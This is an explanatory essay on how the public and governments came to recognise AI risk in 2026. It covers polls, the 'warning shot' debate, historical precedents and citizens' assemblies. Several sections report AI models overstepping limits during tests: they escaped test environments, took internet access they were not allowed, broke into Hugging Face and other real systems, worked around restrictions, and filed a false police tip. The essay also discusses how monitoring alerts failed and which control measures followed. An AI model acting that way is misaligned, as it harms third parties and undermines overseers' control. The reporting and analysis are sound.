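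Data centers were easier to campaign on than superintelligence because candidates could make a simple promise to keep them out of the district. According to Enten, 54% of voters wanted candidates for Congress to oppose data centers locally and 15% wanted candidates to support them, and some Republicans had already changed sides.

No November poll seems to have repeated any of September's questions about extinction, so it is unknown how long the fear lasted. People can also stop paying attention to an issue without changing their minds about it, as they did with nuclear weapons after 1963.

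### The dates for AI as a threat to human survival

| Stage | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2022 | The typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similar |
| Awareness | By mid-September 2026, and probably years earlier | About 85% gave a definite answer about the risk in *Politico*'s poll |
| Expectation | Unsettled | 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% a significant or almost certain one |
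| Salience | Not reached by the end of October 2026 | 1% named technology as the leading problem in September; AI was not among the top three midterm issues |

Feasibility here means that specialists in general took the danger seriously, though individual researchers had done so long before 2022. The awareness date is inferred, because people can rate a risk they have only just heard of. Most respondents to YouGov's October 2025 poll had already called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, so even under a generous definition, the expectation stage cannot be dated to the week of Coxon's resignation.

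## Whether AI warning shots would lead to action

Seven weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning an event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. People who worry about AI had argued for years about whether such an event would lead anyone to act.

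People who write about AI risk have not always meant the same thing by "warning shot." *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, quotes one definition under which only a global catastrophe counts. By that standard, the Hugging Face incident, which injured nobody, was not a warning shot.

### The debate since 2017

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any event would bring agreement in time. Drawing on the smoke-filled room experiment, he argued that people who ignore smoke because others are ignoring it will still leave when a fire alarm rings, although an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. They leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish.

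Yudkowsky argued that AI able to match people at most tasks would come without an alarm of this kind. Even scientists close to an invention often think it is decades away when it is five years away, so experts would still be disagreeing when it was too late to prepare. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the institute where he worked, quotes his conclusion that people who wait will act too late to help much "in the best case".

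The events of September 2026 count somewhat against his view. After Coxon's colleagues endorsed his warning, a senator could call AI frightening without looking odd, which is much of what a fire alarm achieves. But people in a burning building also know where the exit is, while politicians had not agreed in the same way on what to do.

Other researchers hoped that a limited disaster would prompt action where argument had not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 work for this hope and calls the imagined disaster a "Chernobyl moment". There are precedents. According to AI Impacts, Italy closed all its nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and governments agreed two treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another. Governments also agreed a global treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible for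 the ozone hole two years after its discovery in 1985. But scientists had been predicting ozone loss since 1974, and governments had signed a framework agreement about two months before the discovery was published.

A "risk awareness moment", a broader idea from 2023, is the point after which enough of the relevant people are worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. The idea is useful because it does not assume that only a disaster can change minds. An accident could cause such a moment, but so could a book or a resignation. The relevant people depend on the measure. An agreement between companies may need only a few worried executives, while a national law needs officials and perhaps voters. However, the idea is hard to use in advance, because nobody can be sure that drastic measures have become possible until somebody adopts one.

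The main objection in 2025 to the idea that warning shots would lead to action was that people learn little from events they have no framework for understanding. Suppose an AI system running intensive care equipment killed several thousand patients. Hospitals would at first report power failures and faulty software updates, and some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators identified the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Campaigners therefore have to explain the danger beforehand, just as they would if they expected no warning shot.

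The history of nuclear weapons supports much of this objection. The *Lucky Dragon* incident caused far more alarm in Japan, where people already connected nuclear weapons with radiation sickness, than in the United States. But Americans learned what fallout was over the next several years, so people can also develop a framework after the event. The objection is most serious if AI improves too quickly for them to do that.

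By 2026 some people were arguing that past disasters are the wrong comparison for AI. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before passing a law because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so once they understood the danger, they would treat it like the threat of war. They would not need a disaster first, these people argued, just as governments grasped the importance of the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one.

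That example also counts against the argument, since the governments that understood the bomb first responded by building it. Personal danger did not make leaders act quickly on COVID-19 in early 2020 either, and Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, was in intensive care with it that April. The argument is sound for a leader who already believes that AI could kill everyone, but the disagreement is mostly about how leaders would come to believe that.

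### Five steps from an event to a useful response

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different steps in one process. A revealing event has to happen in time. People have to notice it, attribute it to AI and take it as a sign of worse to come, and then somebody has to respond usefully. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is:

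P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Step | Invented probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A revealing event happens in time | 70% | 70% |
| People notice it | 90% | 63% |
| They attribute it to AI | 80% | 50% |
| They take it as a sign of worse to come | 50% | 25% |
| Somebody responds usefully | 20% | 5% |

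Four of the five steps each have at least a 50% chance, but the whole sequence has only a 5% chance. The sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step, a useful response, and improving that step helps most. Raising the chance of a useful response from 20% to 40% would double the total to 10%, while making certain that people noticed the event would raise it only to 5.6%.

The calculation assumes one event, but there may be many. With the invented numbers, each event that happens has a 7.2% chance of leading to a useful response (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). With ten independent events, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.928¹⁰, or about 53%. But real events would not be independent. If the first fails because nobody has a workable proposal, the second will probably fail for the same reason, and people may be used to such news by the third.

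*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists several of these steps as open questions, including which events would matter to which decision-makers and what turns a warning into useful change. It also lists the question of whether researchers could create convincing warnings through controlled demonstrations. A demonstration would be far safer than an accident and could come earlier, but it would be easier to dismiss as staged.

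### Harmful responses and false alarms

A government can also respond to a warning in a way that makes things worse. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them and turned out not to have the weapons the invasion was supposed to remove. AI Impacts gives the milder example of genetically modified food in Europe. Opposition to it rose sharply in many European countries in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease had spread to people in Britain, and led to a virtual moratorium. The disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal, not from genetic modification.

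Suppose that once people see an event as a sign of worse to come, there is a 30% chance of a harmful response and a 20% chance of a useful one. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a warning shot would do harm about 10.8% of the time and good about 7.2% of the time. Someone who hopes for a warning shot is assuming that a useful response is more likely than a harmful one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot could speed up a race between companies or countries. In a simplified version of its reasoning, D is the damage an AI disaster would do, p is the chance a company gives that its own system would be safe, and q is the chance it gives for its rival's. The expected damage is (1 − p)D if the company gets there first and (1 − q)D if the rival does. By going first, the company therefore expects to reduce the damage by:

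(1 − q)D − (1 − p)D = (p − q)D

If the company thinks both systems are equally safe, the difference is zero however large D is, so learning that a disaster would be worse gives it no reason to change course. If it trusts its own system more, with p at 90% and q at 80%, the difference is 0.1D, and an accident that doubled its estimate of D would also double its reason to hurry. Coxon described something close to this second case at Anthropic, where he said staff were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

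The model assumes that somebody will build the system, so it excludes the possibility that everyone stops. It does allow for a warning shot severe enough to bring in new rules, such as making developers liable for damage, which would change what each side stands to gain. It therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that fear alone does not slow a race.

Campaigners also have to decide which events to call warning shots. If they wait for a major accident, it may come too late, but if they raise the alarm over every odd thing a chatbot does, people will stop listening. The head of the CDC lost his job over the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign when the pandemic did not arrive. If only one alarm in ten is real, someone who ignores them all will be right nine times out of ten, but may still be making a bad bet if the real one is a catastrophe and precautions are easy to take. That is an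 argument for taking easy precautions after minor incidents and reserving the term "warning shot" for events that reveal something new.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, some of the models gained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The damage was limited, and the companies still had time to change how they worked.

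OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw similar behaviour in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had been inside its systems. According to ElcomSoft, a security software company, Hugging Face did not yet know which model it was or who was running it. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. The company connected that alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July.

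For five days, people could know that an AI agent had attacked a company but not whose agent it was, until OpenAI told the public. A company could have stayed quiet for longer to avoid embarrassment, so attribution may be harder next time.

The first reports also understated the incident, suggesting that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. In late August, METR and another independent research group, Redwood Research, published a review finding that about 700 had (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). The review was still partial, because OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

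Other incidents were discovered only because someone looked for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into real systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a fourth case, from January, that this search missed. The earliest known incident of this kind at Anthropic therefore went unnoticed for about eight months. Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found further cases involving both companies' models, though the testers had not told the models to stay off the internet (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)).

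### One incident and several lessons

People who agreed on the facts of the attack still disagreed about its significance. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described it as the kind of warning shot that AI safety advocates had long worried about. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported a more reassuring view from security researchers, who called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. They may well have been right about the methods, but an attack that a good defender could have stopped is still worrying if the company running the models took about a week to discover it.

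Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* lists three ways people dismissed the incident. Some called it a marketing stunt, some said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, and some said the models were only copying hacker stories from their training data. The last two are claims about why the models acted as they did, and would not lessen the harm to a company whose data they had taken. The column is weak evidence of what the public thought, because its examples came from replies to its author on the social network Bluesky. The author also disclosed that his fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic.

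A British poll by YouGov in August gives a better idea of wider opinion. In it, 56% held the company that built the AI system most responsible for incidents like these, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Support was 64% for making companies legally liable for damage, 61% for stricter regulation of testing, and 24% for self-regulation. The questions were about blame and rules, so they don't show how many people had already heard of the incidents or saw them as a sign of worse to come.

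Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organizations formed an alliance to promote open-source AI models. According to Platformer, Hugging Face had turned to Chinese open models to defend itself because restrictions on the leading American models' hacking abilities had made them unusable for the task. The alliance could therefore present the incident as a reason for more openness, a lesson many safety advocates thought dangerous. They replied that open models were only months behind the ones that had carried out the attack, and that users can sometimes remove open models' safeguards.

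Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). They could move so fast because they had already written it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this sequence, in which a proposal is ready before the problem that creates an opening for it.

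The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These measures may not have helped in July, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but did not realize that it needed to. When the bill was introduced, Congress had not agreed on any national framework for AI (Roll Call, 2026).

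### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison recorded 1,324 signatures by early August.

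The employees asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in KQ2). They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

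Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it was not a revolt against management either. It is also unclear how much the incident contributed to the letter, because organizers probably need more than a week to agree on a text and collect a thousand signatures across rival companies. The incident may have persuaded some people to sign a letter that was already circulating.

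OpenAI made more concrete changes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, so the pause cannot be credited to the warning shot alone.

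During the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring of models' behaviour and written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it monitors, which is a substantial amount for a company short of computing power. OpenAI estimated afterwards that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This estimate comes from the company's test of its own system on an incident it had already studied, but it suggests that the changes addressed the actual failure.

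Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, warned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

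A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the first round of fixes. This problem was smaller than the one in June, when an alert had not been enough to stop a single test, but it stopped work on the best models for 11 days. OpenAI then removed live internet access from its most advanced training and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

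### Anthropic's October report

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October, reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

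Fortune reported in July that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so the first people to receive this warning had no reason to connect it with AI. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between a company pacing itself by putting safety ahead of speed and pacing the whole field, which requires governments and companies to coordinate in a way that others can check. The incidents of 2026 led to a fair amount of self-pacing. Both companies searched for further failures, published what they found and restricted their models' internet access, but they chose these measures themselves and could reverse them. Toward pacing the whole field, the incidents produced a letter,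 a bill and calls from several chief executives for a slowdown.

Measured against the five steps, the incidents came in time and specialists attributed them to AI, though in several cases months late. Many insiders took them as a sign of worse to come. Whether the public did is less certain, and AI still ranked low among Americans' concerns. The weakest step for government action was agreeing on a response. In 2026 this was difficult less because proposals were lacking than because so many of them conflicted.

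### Building support through everyday harms

One way to avoid depending on warning shots is to build public support around harms that people already worry about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* made this case in November 2025, arguing that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond most to what affects their own lives. Concern about jobs or children could instead make AI a political priority, giving politicians a reason to pass laws that also reduce the larger risks.

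The proposal draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

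These results support part of the argument. AI ranked low on people's own lists, and people worried about specific harms when asked about them. But the results do not establish that worries about jobs and relationships would move AI up those lists.

The American message test that accompanied the proposal has a different limitation, which is that it measured messages only against each other. Participants saw four of 18 messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, 15 times over. This separates messages that people might otherwise all rate highly and shows how much stronger one is than another. But it cannot show whether the extinction messages, which ranked last, persuaded people a little or not at all. Jobs ranked first, yet people in the focus groups rarely connected their fears about work with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

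The claim about death is the weakest of the three reasons. It rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. In 2022 a project called Many Labs 4 repeated a classic experiment from this research in 21 laboratories and failed to find the effect. Coxon's warning also reached a very large audience in September 2026, although it was explicitly about people dying. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* could still be right about this, because attention is not the same as mobilization, and AI ranked low among voters' priorities that autumn.

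The revolt against data centers is the best evidence that everyday harms mobilize people, but it is also a reason to doubt that the resulting pressure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A county board can block a data center, but it has no power over how a laboratory tests its models. Rules to protect children from chatbots, or workers from sudden layoffs, would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The proposal is more promising for measures that cover both kinds of harm, such as legal liability, which could apply to a chatbot that hurts a child and to a model that breaks into another company's systems.

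## Democratic input when recognition comes late

AI companies chose most of their own responses to the incidents of 2026, when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on the early stage of a technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In his account, the technology has become hard to change by the time its effects are known.

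A technology gets harder to change partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points to the groups that form around a technology with an interest in keeping it going. Public recognition adds a further delay. If specialists understand a harm five years before the technology becomes hard to change, and the public takes another four years to understand it, voters have one year to influence the technology before then.

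Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, so that a mistake discovered late does less damage. This requires less foresight than predicting every harm, but someone still has to judge in advance which choices will be hard to reverse.

### Civilian control of the bomb

American voters had no say in whether to build or use the atomic bomb, but the argument over who should control it afterwards was public and fairly quick. The Interim Committee, which had advised using the bomb without warning, also drafted a law on atomic energy. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass a version of it, the May-Johnson bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer and Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories complained about it.

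The Army had helped draft the bill, and critics said it gave the military too much power. The scientists' movement pressed this argument especially hard, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support, and in December, after weeks of daily hearings, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. Atomic Archive reports that General Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. Truman signed a revised version on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima.

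The new law gave the weapons programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made information about the design and production of bombs secret by default, so voters could not easily supervise the commission. After the Bravo test, the commission took nearly a year to publish a detailed account of the fallout.

Late public input therefore changed who controlled the bomb but could not undo the decision to build it. Control was still easy to change because a single government owned the whole programme.

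### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how a colleague telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, in 1971 to object to a planned experiment with a virus that caused tumours in hamsters. The colleague worried that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. Scientists later halted some experiments voluntarily. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume them.

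Specialists warned of danger before any known harm, which Collingridge thought was very difficult to do. But they set the terms largely among themselves, and years of public argument followed.

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for genetic experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Residents packed a hearing at City Hall on 23 June, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments that federal guidelines classed as more dangerous. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created a board of residents to study the risks.

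James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter how he had chosen the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of geneticists because the dispute had begun among scientists and nearly all of them had firm opinions. The members he chose included a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The board could hire scientific consultants and request reports from Harvard and MIT.

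In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. The city then passed what Cambridge Day calls the nation's first local ordinance on genetic experiments. The ordinance went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring safety training and putting representatives of laboratory technicians on the oversight committees, according to the National Library of Medicine. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, told the council that "the spirit of the report was good" (The Harvard Crimson). Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the rules evidently did not drive the research away.

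According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several others protested when the federal government added non-scientists to its own advisory committee, saying that laypeople would not understand the issues. The Cambridge board is good evidence against that objection, at least for a small group with months to study one question. But the city had unusual advantages. Few laboratories had started the work, the council could stop them, and a six-month delay did little harm. The feared epidemics never happened, so we don't know whether the board's safeguards would have stopped one.

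### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

Britain consulted its public about genetically modified (GM) crops twice, first when few people were interested and again when many had made up their minds. In November 1994, before British shops sold any GM food, 16 members of the public questioned experts at a conference organized by London's Science Museum. They gave plant biotechnology qualified support, which received very little attention.

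By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products because customers objected. The government sponsored a public debate, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003, at a cost of about £500,000. It included more than 600 meetings, most organized locally, and people returned nearly 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who answered did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

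Anyone could attend the meetings or fill in a questionnaire, so the results mostly reflected the views of people who already cared. A separate representative survey that summer found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against it. The organizers had also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue and gave them two weeks to learn about it. They became more worried about the risks but more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses.

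The debate was also poorly timed because the government held it before the results of its own large field trials came out that October. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

GM crops reverse the usual form of Collingridge's dilemma. By 2003, people's opinions had become hard to change, even though British farmers were not growing the crops commercially and the technology was still easy to stop.

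### How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work

Citizens' assemblies try to avoid the bias of open meetings by choosing participants at random. Organizers typically send thousands of invitations to random addresses, then select a group from the volunteers that matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. This usually takes several weekends, and organizers often pay members.

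A deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, is mainly a way to measure how opinions change. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it and questions experts, then answers the same questionnaire again. The best versions also survey a control group that does not take part. If A is the share of participants who support a proposal, C is the share of the control group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, the estimated effect of deliberation is:

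Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Suppose support rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 10 of the 15 points.

Size matters more for a deliberative poll than for an assembly. Even with perfect random selection, 60 people give a margin of error of about 13 points, while 1,500 give about 2.5. An assembly of 60 can still produce a well-argued proposal, but a vote of 35 to 25 would be weak evidence of what the country would decide.

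The two methods share some weaknesses. People who agree to give up several weekends may differ from those who refuse, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. Deliberation also changes participants' opinions, so they no longer match those of people who didn't attend. Ireland dealt with this last problem by following its assembly on abortion with a referendum in 2018, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

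### Public input into AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting "constitution" overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's version, and it performed about as well as a comparable model and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its commercial models.

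That effect is real but small. Participants voted on short statements without meeting or studying the subject, so the exercise was closer to an unusually open survey than to an assembly. Anthropic also chose the question. It asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build more powerful models.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, selected from nearly 1,000 applications, to experiment with democratic input. The teams tested ways to collect and compare opinions from many people, and OpenAI then set up an internal group to continue the work. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules in response, though it had not committed in advance to accept the results.

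Governments have gone further in a few places.

| Exercise | Participants | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly on fraudulent advertising, March 2024 | 447 people, recruited through 200,000 random text messages | Parliament passed related rules that July |
| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, February to April 2024 | 60 randomly selected residents | Advice to the government during its presidency of the EU Council |
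| Brussels assembly on digital technology, autumn 2026 | About 65 residents | Recommendations to go to the regional government |

Taiwan's assembly has the strongest claim to have changed a law. Scammers were using AI to imitate famous people in online advertisements, and the participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for the ads. The law that followed required this. But action against fraud was popular, and the digital minister, Audrey Tang, already supported it, so parliament might have acted without the assembly.

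The Belgian panel met after EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so it could influence later policy but not the most important European law on AI. The Brussels assembly (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*) covers digital technology in general and will advise a government with little power over the companies that build leading models.

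The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants citizens' assemblies to feed into international negotiations. Landemore and Tang (2026) go further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* and propose a global assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

The proposal compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. In this game each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes everyone and feeds them all better. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each side, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other side will slow down, doing the same pays when:

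10p > 6, or p > 60%

On these invented numbers, each side would cooperate without being forced if it were reassured about the other. Landemore and Tang think such reassurance requires inspections to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides trust. They hope an assembly could provide that witness.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If either government thinks winning is worth more than a shared slowdown, reassurance will not be enough. It is also unclear why Washington or Beijing would trust randomly selected citizens more than their own intelligence agencies. An assembly could still make it politically easier for a government to accept a slowdown it already wanted.

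### The November 2026 votes on data centers

In November 2026 American voters voted directly on data centers, though not on AI itself. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that proposed various restrictions on construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*); the exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

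Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data centers and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The campaign group Conserve Ohio supported local charter changes in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten approved them. Earlier, in June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centers (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

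Forty wins out of 41 overstate how united the country was, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. The votes also took place in only a few dozen of some 20,000 American cities and towns. The 77% figure is more informative and is close to the three-quarters of voters who opposed a nearby data center in national polls that summer.

Data centers also featured in campaigns for higher office. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the winning candidates for governor in Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction. In Texas the new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president,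 Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars through a network of groups, with little result.

These candidates did not necessarily win because of data centers. As Ruddock points out, one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices and the conduct of the Trump administration. A candidate who won for those reasons would still take office having promised to restrict data centers.

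### Whether a vote on data centers is a vote on AI

Some researchers think opposition to data centers has little to do with AI. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) reports that the researcher Andy Masley reviewed the polls and concluded that local harms mattered more than doubts about AI or technology companies. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, quoted in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, thinks people judge data centers like other large developments, by what it would be like to live near them.

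*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that people mainly dislike AI, big technology companies and new construction, and that they "latch onto" complaints about water. Better information about water or tax revenue shifts opinion by only a few points, less than one would expect if those were the real objections. The essay also quotes an estimate, based on Gallup's figures, that negative views of AI itself directly explain only 14% of the opposition, but responds that people don't know why they are opposed.

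That reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no stated reason could count against it. The essay's historical comparison is a better argument. In 1965 a proposal to bring federal records together in a National Data Center caused an outcry in the United States. The legal scholar Arthur Miller called such proposals a "lightning rod" for vague discontent about computers. People could object to a particular building more easily than to computing in general.

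The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults to try to separate their motives for supporting or opposing data centers. Almost 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five influences listed, including AI development, had affected their judgment, so the results provide little evidence about which mattered most.

The survey also asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% wanted more than $1 million. Most of them therefore put a price on their objection, as they might with a noisy road, but a substantial minority seemed to object on principle. Hypothetical prices are unreliable, though, and someone could dislike AI and still take the money.

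Money was also part of many people's objection to the industry itself. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters reported by Fortune (2026), 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers, and 59% cited the belief that corporations would receive most of the gains from AI. The second reason is an opinion about AI, but not about dangerous models.

The November votes are best read as a refusal to host data centers, partly out of distrust of AI. They do not establish that voters wanted slower AI research, although polls that asked about this directly found majorities in favour. Local bans could also leave the pace of AI much the same, because construction may move elsewhere. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that people chose this target because technology companies need land, zoning and permits, which ordinary people control.

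### An unpublished framework for testing AI models

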